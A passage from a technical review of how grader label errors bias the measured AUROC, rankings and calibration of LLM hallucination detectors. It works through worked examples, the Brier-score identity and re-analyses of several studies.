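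With 1,000 answers, 50 label errors and a true AUROC of 0.90, the errors shift the measured AUROC by 0.04 on average and 0.10 in the worst case. The worst case can also differ between detectors. Suppose all 50 errors are correct answers marked incorrect, and two detectors each have a true AUROC of 0.90. If the first detector ranks those 50 answers below all the others, the wrong labels make all its ranking mistakes count as correct, and its measured AUROC is 1.00. If the second ranks them above all the others, its measured AUROC is 0.81.

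These bounds assume balanced data. Label errors can again change the AUROC more for strong models, because few of their answers are incorrect. Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers are correct, a detector separates correct from incorrect answers perfectly, and 10 correct answers (1% of the total) are marked incorrect. If those 10 are the detector's most confident answers, its AUROC falls to 0.83, because each remaining correct answer ranks above only 50 of the 60 answers labelled incorrect. If they are the correct answers it was least confident in, its AUROC stays at 1.00. On balanced data, 10 errors could change the AUROC by at most 0.02.

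### Eight answers that reverse a ranking

A dependent error is more likely at some detector scores than at others. Consider four correct answers, C1 to C4, and four wrong ones, W1 to W4. C3 and C4 are long, and the grader rejects them both for that reason. Detector L has low confidence in long answers, while detector D does not. From highest to lowest confidence, they rank the answers as follows:

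- L: C1, C2, W1, W2, C3, W3, C4, W4
- D: C3, C4, C1, W1, C2, W2, W3, W4

D is clearly better, with only one pair in the wrong order. The grader's labels give the opposite result:

| | Detector L | Detector D |
|---|---|---|
| True AUROC | 11/16 = 0.69 | 15/16 = 0.94 |
| C1 and C2 against the four wrong answers | 8 wins of 8 | 7 wins of 8 |
| C1 and C2 against C3 and C4 | 4 wins of 4 | 0 wins of 4 |
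| Observed AUROC | 12/12 = 1.00 | 7/12 = 0.58 |

Most of the reversal comes from the third row, which compares correct answers with other correct answers. AUROC should never include such comparisons. If the errors were independent, each detector would win about half of these four comparisons, but L wins all four and D wins none. L also benefits because its five mistakes all involved C3 or C4, which no longer count as correct.

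If the grader had rejected two correct answers at random, D's expected score would still have been higher than L's (0.79 versus 0.63), so the number of errors is not the problem.

Ilia and Aziz trace how one label error affects every pair that includes the mislabeled answer. When the grader rejects a correct answer (a strict error), each properly accepted answer with higher confidence than the rejected one adds a win that should not count. Each wrong answer with higher confidence removes a loss, because both answers now have the same label. Answers with lower confidence have the opposite effects. A strict error therefore helps a detector that gave the rejected answer low confidence and hurts one that gave it high confidence. A lenient error does the reverse.

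Marking a correct answer wrong raises the AUROC if the detector's confidence in that answer is low enough, and how low depends on the proportion of answers that are correct. If half are correct, the AUROC rises when at least as many correct answers rank above the mislabeled one as wrong answers rank below it. If nearly all are correct, the AUROC rises when the share of correct answers ranked above the mislabeled one is greater than about the AUROC itself. In that case, if the detector has an AUROC of 0.90, the mislabeled answer must rank in roughly the lowest tenth of correct answers.

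### Mutual bias

Santilli and colleagues call it mutual bias when the same factor affects both the detector's scores and the grader's errors. Usually neither the detector nor the grader uses the other's output. If their outputs are still related among answers with the same true label, something in the question or the answer must be influencing both.

Santilli and colleagues' main example is answer length. A sequence probability is a product of numbers below 1, so longer answers tend to get lower confidence. Graders that use token F1 or ROUGE-L F1 also wrongly reject long answers more often. The detector therefore appears to detect errors when it is only measuring length. They confirmed this pattern on real answers.

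Language model graders can have a related problem, because long answers often add details that are missing from the key. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) distinguishes two standards for an answer. Under reference faithfulness, the key must support everything in the answer. Under factual correctness, the answer must not contradict the key or make any false specific claim. A correct answer with an extra true detail fails the first standard but passes the second.

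One study compared seven language model graders with human labels for factual correctness. On 300 answers from Llama-3-8B, GPT-5.4 rejected 110 of the 166 correct answers when its prompt asked for faithfulness, and 20 when it asked for factual correctness. The number of incorrect answers it accepted rose from 1 to 13. If these errors did not depend on the detector's scores, a true AUROC of 0.90 would appear as 0.71 with the first prompt and 0.81 with the second.

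Errors caused by added details probably correlate with the scores of a detector that reacts to length. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the elaborations from answers graded for faithfulness, the strict error rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. 45 correct answers changed from rejected to accepted, and only 4 changed the other way. Since the researchers changed the answers and kept the prompt, this is good evidence that the elaborations caused many of the rejections.

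Other shared factors are harder to notice. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could lower a model's confidence and reduce the overlap with the answer key. When a language model grades answers and the detector uses stated confidence, writing style may affect both. Hedging is a likely example, since it made some graders reject more correct answers. Using one language model as both grader and detector is even riskier, because it can make the same mistake in both roles. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) similarly found that, with 15% of test labels wrong, random flips made detectors look worse, while labels from language models made detectors based on language models look better.

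### When dependence raises or lowers the AUROC

Santilli and colleagues argue that the direction of the correlation determines the direction of the bias. If the grader is more likely to wrongly accept answers with high confidence and wrongly reject those with low confidence, the detector's chance of winning rises in all four kinds of pair. They conclude that the observed AUROC must then be higher than the true one, and that it must be lower if the correlation is reversed.

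The first conclusion is too strong. The correlation raises AUROC above what independent errors would give, but independent errors would have lowered it, so the net effect can still be a loss. Suppose a detector ranks four correct answers, C1 to C4, above four wrong ones, W1 to W4, and the grader wrongly rejects C2 and C4. These two have lower confidence on average than the accepted answers, so the correlation raises the detector's AUROC. The detector ranks the accepted answer higher in 11 of the 12 pairs of accepted and rejected answers, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. That is above the 0.83 expected if the grader rejected two correct answers at random, but below the true value of 1.00. The second conclusion holds for detectors better than chance, because the correlation then lowers AUROC further than independent errors would.

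A large increase in AUROC under automated labels is a sign of dependent error, because independent errors can't raise the expected AUROC of a detector that is better than chance. Ilia and Aziz found such an increase for predictive entropy, a detector that measures how widely a model's probability spreads over possible answers. On TriviaQA answers from Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC was 0.67 with human labels and averaged 0.96 with the least accurate graders. The test had only 100 questions, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

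Ielanskyi and colleagues offer a formula for errors that fall on particular answers. Let *U* be the detector's true AUROC among the answers with right labels, and *F* its true AUROC among the mislabelled ones. In the notation used here, their result is

observed AUROC = (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)*U* − *abF* + (*a* + *b*)/2.

This formula reduces to the one for independent errors if *U* and *F* both equal *A*. It shows that a detector's AUROC can rise or fall depending on how well the detector ranks the answers that the grader labels correctly. But the formula still assumes that the detector wins half of the pairs in which both answers are truly correct or both are truly incorrect, and dependent errors can make that assumption false.

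On the eight answers, the formula predicts 0.83 for detector L and 0.75 for detector D. It correctly predicts the reversed order but underestimates the gap, since the actual values are 1.00 and 0.58. Ielanskyi and colleagues checked the formula on synthetic random data and found no practical bias, but its assumption probably held in that data. To account fully for the label errors, we need the detector's actual win rate in each of the four kinds of pair, and therefore true labels for at least a sample of answers.

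Medical researchers face the same problem when judging a new test against an imperfect reference test. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* describes how reference errors commonly make a test look less accurate when they are independent of the test's own errors, and more accurate when the two strongly share errors. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations comparing two tests, in which the difference in accuracy was strongly biased only when one test's errors correlated strongly with the reference's and the other's did not. Detectors L and D are in much the same position, since only L shares the grader's problem with long answers.

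Label errors that depend on the example can still leave the best ranking unchanged. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that for a broad class of such errors, a training method that finds the best ranking under the noisy labels, given enough data, also finds the best ranking under the true ones. Because this result concerns only the best possible ranking, it does not guarantee that two imperfect detectors will have the same order under noisy labels as under true ones.

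A grader's error rates aren't enough to determine that order either. L and D were scored against the same labels, with *s* = 0.5 and *l* = 0, but one's AUROC rose by 0.31 while the other's fell by 0.35. Ilia and Aziz found that graders with similar accuracy could produce quite different rankings of detectors, so they recommend checking a grader on the detectors being compared as well as on the answers.

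## Detector rankings re-measured with better labels

Four studies have measured how much the choice of grader changes detector rankings. Each changed only the labels and kept the answers and detector scores fixed, so the differences in AUROC come from the graders. The studies differ mainly in which labels they treat as the standard.

| Study | Answering models | Datasets | Detectors | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
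| Santilli and colleagues | Falcon, Mistral and Qwen2.5 | TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open, SimpleQA | 8 | graders that agree best with people |
| *The Illusion of Progress* | Llama 3.1 and Mistral | NQ-Open, SQuAD, TriviaQA | 6, plus 3 measures of length | GPT-4o-mini |
| Ielanskyi and colleagues | Llama 3, Phi-3.5 and Qwen2.5 | CoQA, SQuAD, TriviaQA | 14 | average over several language-model graders |
| Ilia and Aziz | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | TriviaQA, AmbigQA | 7 | human labels |

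All the answering models date from 2023 or 2024.

### Answer length as a detector

Answer length can serve as a crude detector, with longer answers getting lower confidence. Santilli and colleagues included this baseline when they compared detectors under seven graders. They asked each model for one brief but complete sentence per question, and averaged each detector's AUROC over models and datasets. Length was competitive with the other detectors under graders that measure word overlap or compare numerical representations of the texts, but it came last under graders that use language models.

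The real detectors changed places too. Sequence probability, probes and perplexity moved the most. (As a detector, perplexity uses the average log-probability per token, so a long answer does not automatically get lower confidence.)

To decide which ranking to trust, the researchers compared the graders with their 450 human-labelled answers. Three graders agreed best with the annotators: Qwen2.5-72B with a grading prompt, AlignScore (a smaller model trained to compare the content of two texts), and ROUGE-L recall with a cut-off of 1.0. The detector rankings these three produced were also more alike, as expected from graders that make few errors.

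This evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not rank the detectors by the human labels. The labels also cover only one of the four models. The annotators had to compare each answer with the key and ignore their own knowledge, so a true answer missing from the key counted as wrong.

*The Illusion of Progress* reports how strongly six detectors' scores correlate with answer length:

| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
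|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| eRank | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.31 | −0.75 |
| LogDet | −0.19 | 0.31 |

The two detectors at the top both use the model's internal activations. EigenScore measures how much the activations vary across several sampled answers. eRank, short for effective rank, measures how many independent directions the activations for one answer occupy. If *p*ₖ is the share of the *k*-th eigenvalue in the total for the activations' covariance matrix, then

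eRank = exp(−Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ).

If the activations come from an answer of *n* tokens, at most *n* eigenvalues are above zero, so eRank can't exceed *n*. This limit alone would tend to make eRank grow with answer length.

The researchers also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds length but no information. Under ROUGE-L labels, a detector's AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 without repetition to 0.964 with four repetitions. The detector appears to be perplexity, because the starting values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match perplexity's values in the main results. The starting value for SQuAD does not match, since it is 0.842 in this experiment and 0.516 in the main results.

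The studies disagree about whether answer length is still useful with better labels. In *The Illusion of Progress*, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and examples in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral. Of the nine detectors and length measures, only semantic entropy did better, at 0.732. Answer length also ranked in the top three in about 31% of Ielanskyi and colleagues' comparisons with language-model graders.

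The prompts may explain part of the disagreement, since one-sentence answers probably vary less in length. Abstentions may explain more of it. *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal is usually longer than a short answer such as "Paris". With examples in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, or about 27% of the answers that GPT-4o-mini did not accept. Mistral refused only 117, so its wrong answers probably do tend to be longer than its correct ones, unless GPT-4o-mini wrongly rejects too many long answers.

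### From ROUGE-L to GPT-4o-mini

The largest changes in that study came from Mistral's answers to NQ-Open when the prompt contained no examples. The table gives each detector's AUROC, with its rank in brackets.

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | GPT-4o-mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 (1) | 0.634 (6) |
| eRank | 0.925 (2) | 0.678 (2) |
| Average length of samples | 0.890 (3) | 0.643 (5) |
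| EigenScore | 0.873 (4) | 0.669 (3) |
| Perplexity | 0.852 (5) | 0.584 (7) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 (6) | 0.729 (1) |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 (7) | 0.645 (4) |
| LogDet | 0.628 (8) | 0.508 (9) |
| Variation in sample length | 0.516 (9) | 0.512 (8) |

ROUGE-L marked only 7.8% of these answers correct, presumably mostly the shortest ones, so answer length alone nearly reproduces its labels. Semantic entropy moved from sixth place to first, although its AUROC fell.

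The paper's abstract mentions drops of up to 45.9%, which is the figure for perplexity in this table. That figure is the drop of 0.268 divided by the lower AUROC, 0.584. Relative to the starting AUROC of 0.852, the drop is 31%. Neither percentage is very informative, because random guessing already scores 0.5. Perplexity's lead over chance shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of 76%. The paper also uses both methods of calculation for the same drop in Llama's average eRank score, from 0.765 to 0.638, giving it as 20.2% in one table and 16.7% in another.

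The gap between the graders was smaller when the prompt included five examples of short answers. The averages below cover the three datasets and, for AUROC, the six detectors other than the length measures.

| Model and prompt | Accuracy, ROUGE-L | Accuracy, GPT-4o-mini | AUROC, ROUGE-L | AUROC, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no examples | 14% | 43% | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Mistral, five examples | 30% | 43% | 0.76 | 0.68 |
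| Llama, no examples | 34% | 46% | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Llama, five examples | 38% | 39% | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Llama's AUROCs barely changed on average when it had examples to follow, and the two graders also nearly agreed on its accuracy. For Mistral, however, the examples doubled the average AUROC drop for one detector, length-normalised entropy, from about 0.05 to 0.10.

Under GPT-4o-mini, scores rose in 8 of the 36 comparisons without examples and 12 of the 36 with them. Llama's length-normalised entropy, for example, rose from 0.521 to 0.605 on NQ-Open. If ROUGE-L's errors were independent of what the detectors measure, better labels should raise the score of every detector that beats chance. The large drops for eRank and answer length suggest that the errors depended on something those detectors also measure.

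GPT-4o-mini also makes mistakes, so its labels do not give the true AUROC. If its error rates on the study's 200 human-labelled answers held for all of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, and its errors were independent of perplexity, they would reduce perplexity's measured lead over chance by about a fifth. Perplexity's true AUROC would then be about 0.60, still far below 0.852. GPT-4o-mini probably does better on the full dataset, because the 200 answers overrepresent disputed cases. Errors that depend on perplexity could still distort the ranking, and the study has too few human labels to rule them out.

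None of the 216 published AUROCs for individual datasets is below 0.5, which is odd because a dozen are within 0.02 of it. This would happen if the researchers reversed the direction of any detector that did worse than chance. If so, a detector could do better than chance under one grader and worse than chance under the other, and the results wouldn't show it.

The paper also reports even larger changes in PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Comparing PR-AUC between the two graders is misleading, because random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the share of answers labeled as hallucinations, and that share depends on the grader. For Mistral on TriviaQA without examples, it is 71% under ROUGE-L and 35% under GPT-4o-mini. Semantic entropy's PR-AUC fell from 0.808 to 0.510, but its margin over random guessing grew from about 0.10 to 0.16.

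Researchers still use ROUGE-L to test new detectors. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a detector related to eRank and labels answers from Llama 2 and Mistral with ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.5. Since eRank's AUROC fell so much with GPT-4o-mini's labels, the new detector's results may also partly reflect answer length.

### Choosing a grader to favour a detector

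Ielanskyi and colleagues tested how much a researcher could gain by choosing the grader that suits a given detector. They counted how often each of 14 detectors ranked in the top three across models and datasets, first with an average over language-model graders and then with the grader and settings that most favoured that detector.

| Detector | Top three, reference | Top three, favourable grader |
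|---|---|---|
| Minimum token probability | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| G-NLL | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Answer length | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Predictive entropy | 0% | 18.8% |
| TokenSAR | 6.2% | 6.2% |

Minimum token probability uses only the least likely token in the answer. G-NLL is the negative log-probability of the answer produced by choosing the most likely token at every step. TokenSAR, the only one of the 14 that gained nothing, gives more weight to tokens that matter more to the meaning.

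The detectors' top-three percentages can add up to at most 300% when each comparison has a single ranking, but they add up to 525% when each detector is scored with a grader that favours it. Fourteen research teams could therefore each pick a grader and report results that cannot all hold under one set of labels.

The exact gains are uncertain because some rows may compare different sets of model and dataset combinations. The reference percentages are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests 16 combinations, but four of the percentages for favourable graders are not, including perplexity's 44.4%. The experiment doesn't show that anyone has chosen a grader to gain an advantage, but a researcher could gain one by accident, for example by copying a grader from an earlier paper.

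The researchers traced some of the disagreement between graders to a software fault. ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighbouring words, and BLEU compares sequences of up to four. A widely used implementation returns zero if the answer or the key is too short to contain such a sequence, and most of the keys have only one or two words. Many correct answers therefore fail automatically. Even so, the detector rankings from ROUGE-2 and BLEU were closer to the language models' rankings than those from the other ROUGE scores were. Two graders can evidently produce similar rankings even if one of them labels answers badly.

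Answer matching is unnecessary on tasks that a program can check exactly. The researchers used two: BigCodeBench, which runs tests on generated code, and COLLIE, which checks whether a text meets formal requirements. On COLLIE, most language-model graders failed to reproduce the detector ranking from the exact labels. Only the largest graders, with a prompt adapted to the task, produced a ranking that correlated with it. COLLIE is harder for graders than trivia because very different texts can meet the same requirements, so a grader that compares a text with a reference may reject a valid one.

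### Rankings by human labels

Only Ilia and Aziz used human labels to rank the detectors. They took 100 questions from TriviaQA and, from AmbigQA, 100 ambiguous and 100 unambiguous questions. They collected answers to each of these three sets from four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 12 settings with 100 answers each.

One of the researchers labelled every answer as correct or incorrect according to the key. The graders ranged from exact match to GPT-5.4-mini. The study sorts them by F1, here the harmonic mean of a grader's precision and recall with "correct" as the positive class, not the token F1 of a single answer. It classes graders as good above 0.7, medium between 0.3 and 0.7, and bad below 0.3.

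For Llama 8B on TriviaQA, the best detector was stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.92 under human labels. Under good graders it lost 0.11 on average, and under medium graders 0.22. Averaging the published figures over all the settings gives a clearer view of the pattern:

| | Human labels | Good graders | Medium graders | Bad graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the best detector | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
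| AUROC of the worst detector | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Rank of the best detector | 1 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Rank of the worst detector | 7 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 4.1 |

"Best" and "worst" refer to the human ranking in each setting. The medium column covers only 11 settings. Under bad graders, the worst detector had a higher average AUROC than the best one. With seven detectors, a random order would give each an average rank of 4, so the bad graders' rankings contained almost no information about which detector was best or worst.

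Independent label errors lower the best detector's AUROC the most, so they can explain part of this. But the worst detector's gain of 0.12 requires errors that depend on its scores.

Chance may also contribute. A detector that ranks first of seven on 100 answers has probably been a little lucky with those labels, and some of that luck disappears when the labels change. Likewise, the detector in last place has probably been a little unlucky. This effect should be small for good graders, because their labels mostly match the human ones.

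Ilia and Aziz also tested whether a grader's F1 predicts how well it ranks detectors. They compared each grader's ranking with the human one using rank-biased overlap. This measure averages the share of detectors that two rankings have in common in the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, giving each step 0.9 times the weight of the one before. Graders with a higher F1 tended to produce rankings closer to the human one, but the closeness varied considerably even among graders with an F1 of 0.8 to 0.9.

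F1 is a poor guide because it can be high even for a grader that accepts every answer. If 70% of a model's answers are correct, such a grader has a precision of 0.7, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.82. The study would class it as good, but researchers could not compute an AUROC from its labels because it marks no answers incorrect.

Graders with similar F1 scores can also hurt different detectors. For Llama 8B on TriviaQA, the three best graders were GPT-5.4-mini, Llama 8B itself and ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.1. ROUGE-L's mistakes seemed to hurt stated confidence more, while GPT-5.4-mini's seemed to hurt sequence probability more.

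### Conflicting winners and small samples

All four studies found that changing the grader can change the order of the detectors, but the best detector differed between studies. In *The Illusion of Progress*, semantic entropy had the highest average AUROC under GPT-4o-mini's labels in three of the four combinations of model and prompt. It did not come first in any of Ilia and Aziz's 12 settings. Semantic confidence, which measures how often a model's sampled answers don't contradict its main answer, ranked first in three of those settings and last in two.

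The studies' results are compatible, though they also seem to disagree about the direction of the bias. With better labels, most detectors looked worse in *The Illusion of Progress*, while the best detectors looked better in Ilia and Aziz's study. Mistral's long answers gave detectors that track length an unearned advantage under ROUGE-L, and the weakest detectors in Ilia and Aziz's study gained from bad graders in a similar way.

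Some of the conflicts may be due to chance. With 100 answers, half of them correct, an AUROC of 0.78 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.69 to 0.87 by a standard approximation. For Qwen 7B on the ambiguous questions, the best detector scored 0.68 and the fourth-best 0.65, so their order could easily change with another 100 questions.

Comparisons between detectors are more precise than these intervals suggest, because the detectors score the same answers and share much of the sampling error. If each AUROC has a standard error σ and the errors have a correlation *r*, the difference has a standard error of

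σ√(2(1 − *r*)).

In the example, σ is about 0.046. If *r* is 0.8, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±0.06, so a lead of 0.03 could still be due to chance. Halving that interval takes four times as many answers.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) estimates such intervals without assuming a value for *r*. The method draws answers at random with replacement, computes both AUROCs from the same draw, repeats the process many times, and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

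Ilia and Aziz also drew ten samples from their data for each setting and saw similar patterns. But each sample had only 20 questions, so this is a weak check on the order of individual detectors. A second annotator labelled the answers in two of the 12 settings and reached similar results. Chance-corrected agreement between the annotators was 0.88 on TriviaQA and 0.75 on the ambiguous questions.

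Newer graders may cause much smaller distortions. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), a language-model grader labelled 400 answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Its chance-corrected agreement with two human annotators was between 0.92 and 0.98, about as high as the annotators' agreement with each other. But on Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, five detectors that use token probabilities scored within 0.03 of one another on each of five short-answer datasets, so even a few dependent errors could change their order.

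## How label errors distort calibration claims

Label errors change the measured accuracy at each level of confidence, so they can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident or hide the overconfidence of a badly calibrated one. Independent errors preserve the expected ranking of detectors by AUROC but can reverse their ranking by Brier score.

### The observed reliability curve

A reliability curve shows the accuracy of a model's answers at each level of confidence. For a perfectly calibrated model the curve is the diagonal, because answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

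Take all the answers at one confidence level, and let *m* be the share that is truly correct. The grader accepts a fraction 1 − *s* of the correct answers and a fraction *l* of the incorrect ones. If its errors are independent, *s* and *l* are the same at every level, and

observed accuracy = (1 − *s*)*m* + *l*(1 − *m*) = *l* + (1 − *s* − *l*)*m*.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) derives the same line for human annotators. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) derives it for image classifiers, assuming that a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes.

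With *s* = 0.20 and *l* = 0.05, the line is 0.05 + 0.75*m*. A perfectly calibrated model then gets these results:

| Stated confidence and true accuracy | Observed accuracy | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5% | −2.5 points |
| 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 50% | 42.5% | 7.5 points |
| 70% | 57.5% | 12.5 points |
| 90% | 72.5% | 17.5 points |

The observed curve crosses the diagonal at *m* = *l*/(*s* + *l*), here 20%. The model looks overconfident above that point, where strict errors outnumber lenient ones, and underconfident below it. With a grader that makes no lenient errors, like exact match in Feng and colleagues' pilot, a calibrated model looks overconfident at every confidence level above zero.

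A model's apparent overconfidence equals its true overconfidence plus *sm* − *l*(1 − *m*), the share of answers with strict errors minus the share with lenient errors.

The effect of label errors on ECE depends on the confidences the model states. If the model in the table spreads its answers evenly over 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.085. If it always states 90%, its ECE rises to 0.175. Label errors can also lower ECE. A model that always states 72.5% but is right 90% of the time has a true ECE of 0.175 and an observed ECE of 0. With fixed bins, label errors can't change ECE by more than the share of wrong labels, even if the errors are dependent. If 10% of the labels are wrong, an observed ECE of 0.45 means the true ECE is at least 0.35.

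Collecting more answers does not remove the bias. Hanada and Futami point out that a majority vote over several annotators may not remove it either.

A calibration curve also flattens when a model's confidence tracks accuracy only loosely, so a flat curve doesn't prove that the labels are bad. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that 11 models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. The models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Strict errors would produce the opposite pattern, because the grader has more correct answers to reject on an easy test.

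Most of that study's tests also need no answer matching. Several are multiple choice. In another, LifeEval, a model guesses a person's age at death to within some number of years, and the true probability of success comes from life tables. On its hardest questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2% when the true probability was 9.6%. Overconfidence is therefore not just a product of bad grading, at least on hard questions.

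### Errors that hide overconfidence

If the grader's errors depend on confidence, *s* and *l* become functions of confidence. Menon and colleagues give the general formula, in which each confidence level has its own line. The grader then hides overconfidence at any confidence level where it makes more lenient errors than strict ones.

Suppose a model states 90% confidence for a group of answers but gets 70% of them right. If the grader accepts all the correct answers and two thirds of the wrong ones, the observed accuracy is 90% and the model appears perfectly calibrated on that group.

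The small Llama grader in the hedging experiment described earlier accepted 95% of correct answers and 53% of wrong ones when they contained no hedging. If a model gave such answers with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, its measured accuracy would be about 82%, so its overconfidence would appear to be about 8 points instead of 20. When answers were hedged, the same grader accepted only 48% of correct ones and 13% of wrong ones. A model that gave hedged answers with 50% confidence and 50% accuracy would then appear to be right about 30% of the time, so it would look overconfident when it was not.

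A model that has memorised a benchmark's wrong keys can benefit in a similar way, because it will probably repeat them with high confidence.

### Recalibration with wrong labels

Researchers often correct a model's confidence by fitting a map from stated confidence to observed accuracy. If the labels contain errors, the map matches confidence to the observed accuracy instead of the true accuracy. In the first example, where label errors make the model look overconfident, the map would lower a correct confidence of 90% to 72.5% and leave the model underconfident.

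Temperature scaling divides a classifier's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Penso found that on medical images with noisy labels, it could leave the classifier worse calibrated than before. *LWCal* (2026) reports that three other common calibration methods are also unreliable with corrupted labels. Its remedy gives less weight to labels that contradict the model's own score. For an overconfident language model, this could backfire by giving less weight to correct labels when the model is confidently wrong.

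*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) measured the effect of label errors on a small classifier. The researchers corrupted the labels used both to train the classifier and to set its temperature.

| Labels | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | +6.6 points | 7.0% |
| 10% wrong at random | −4.6 points | 6.4% |
| 20% wrong at random | −12.3 points | 13.1% |
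| 40% wrong at random | −24.3 points | 24.4% |
| 20% wrong, between easily confused classes | −7.2 points | 8.9% |

With 10% of labels wrong, the classifier went from overconfident to underconfident while its ECE improved slightly. ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction, so it can fail to show this change. Each noisy result comes from a single run, and the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from wrong labels in training and how much from wrong labels in setting the temperature.

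### The Brier identity

Developers often compare several confidence rules (methods of assigning each answer a probability of being correct) and keep the one with the lowest Brier score. Feng and colleagues derive exactly how grading errors affect this choice.

For one answer, let *p* and *q* be the confidences from rules P and Q, *y* the true label and *g* the grader's label. Under the grader's label, the difference between the two squared errors is

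(*p* − *g*)² − (*q* − *g*)² = *p*² − *q*² − 2*g*(*p* − *q*).

The same expression with *y* in place of *g* gives the true difference. Subtracting it cancels the squares and leaves

grader's difference − true difference = −2(*p* − *q*)(*g* − *y*).

Averaging over all answers gives the shift in the Brier comparison. A negative shift favours P. Each grading error therefore affects the comparison in proportion to how much the two rules disagree on that answer, and has no effect where they agree.

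In one example from the pilot, exact match rejected a correct answer. Raw confidence was 1.00, and a recalibrated rule gave 0.72. The recalibrated rule was worse by 0.08 under the true label but appeared better by 0.48 under exact match. The label error therefore shifted the comparison by −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56, in favour of the recalibrated rule.

Strict errors always favour the less confident rule, so they add up instead of cancelling out, even when they are independent. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, one rule always states 90%, and another always states 72.5%. Their true Brier scores are 0.090 and 0.121, where lower is better. With the error rates used above, the scores become 0.230 and 0.199, so the worse rule appears better, and a larger test would make that wrong ranking more certain.

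### A confidence rule chosen with exact match

Feng and colleagues ran a pilot to test whether this happens in practice. They took 100 questions each from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Of the 300 questions, 55 had already been used in development. They used 107 of the remaining 245 to fit the rules, 48 to choose between them and 90 to test the choice.

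Two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-8B, answered the questions and then gave a probability that each answer was correct. The candidate rules included this raw confidence, a constant, and confidence recalibrated with either Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the labels, or isotonic regression, which fits steps that never go down. For Qwen, the researchers could also start from its token probabilities.

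They fitted and chose the rules separately for each model and dataset, using only exact-match labels, and fixed every choice before human annotators labelled the 180 test answers.

On the 141 answers that the annotators judged correct or incorrect, the chosen rules had a Brier score 0.239 better than raw confidence under exact match, but 0.103 worse under the human labels (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166). Exact match's only errors were that it rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%). By the identity, a swing of 0.342 from 48 errors means that the chosen rules gave those answers, on average, about 0.50 less confidence than the model had stated.

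The table gives the Brier scores under human labels.

| Model and dataset | Answers | Rule chosen with exact match | Raw confidence | Chosen rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, NQ-Open | 20 | isotonic, stated confidence | 0.186 | 0.502 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 20 | Platt, token probability | 0.151 | 0.225 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 26 | isotonic, token probability | 0.154 | 0.243 |
| DeepSeek, NQ-Open | 23 | constant | 0.083 | 0.302 |
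| DeepSeek, TriviaQA | 25 | constant | 0.041 | 0.004 |
| DeepSeek, HotpotQA | 27 | isotonic, stated confidence | 0.104 | 0.118 |
| All | 141 | | 0.117 | 0.220 |

Raw confidence did better than the constant in five of the six groups, but the groups are small, and only DeepSeek's result on NQ-Open has an interval that excludes zero. The exception was DeepSeek on TriviaQA, where the constant's score of 0.004 implies that DeepSeek got all 25 questions right and that the constant was about 0.94.

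In practice, label errors make a system abstain needlessly. The next table compares the chosen rules with raw confidence, per 100 answers, for a system that answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold. The net benefit is 1 point for each correct answer accepted, minus 1, 4 or 9 points for each wrong one accepted, depending on the threshold.

| Threshold | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Change in net benefit |
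|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28.4 | 2.8 | −25.5 |
| 0.8 | 57.4 | 7.8 | −26.2 |
| 0.9 | 56.7 | 7.8 | +13.5 |

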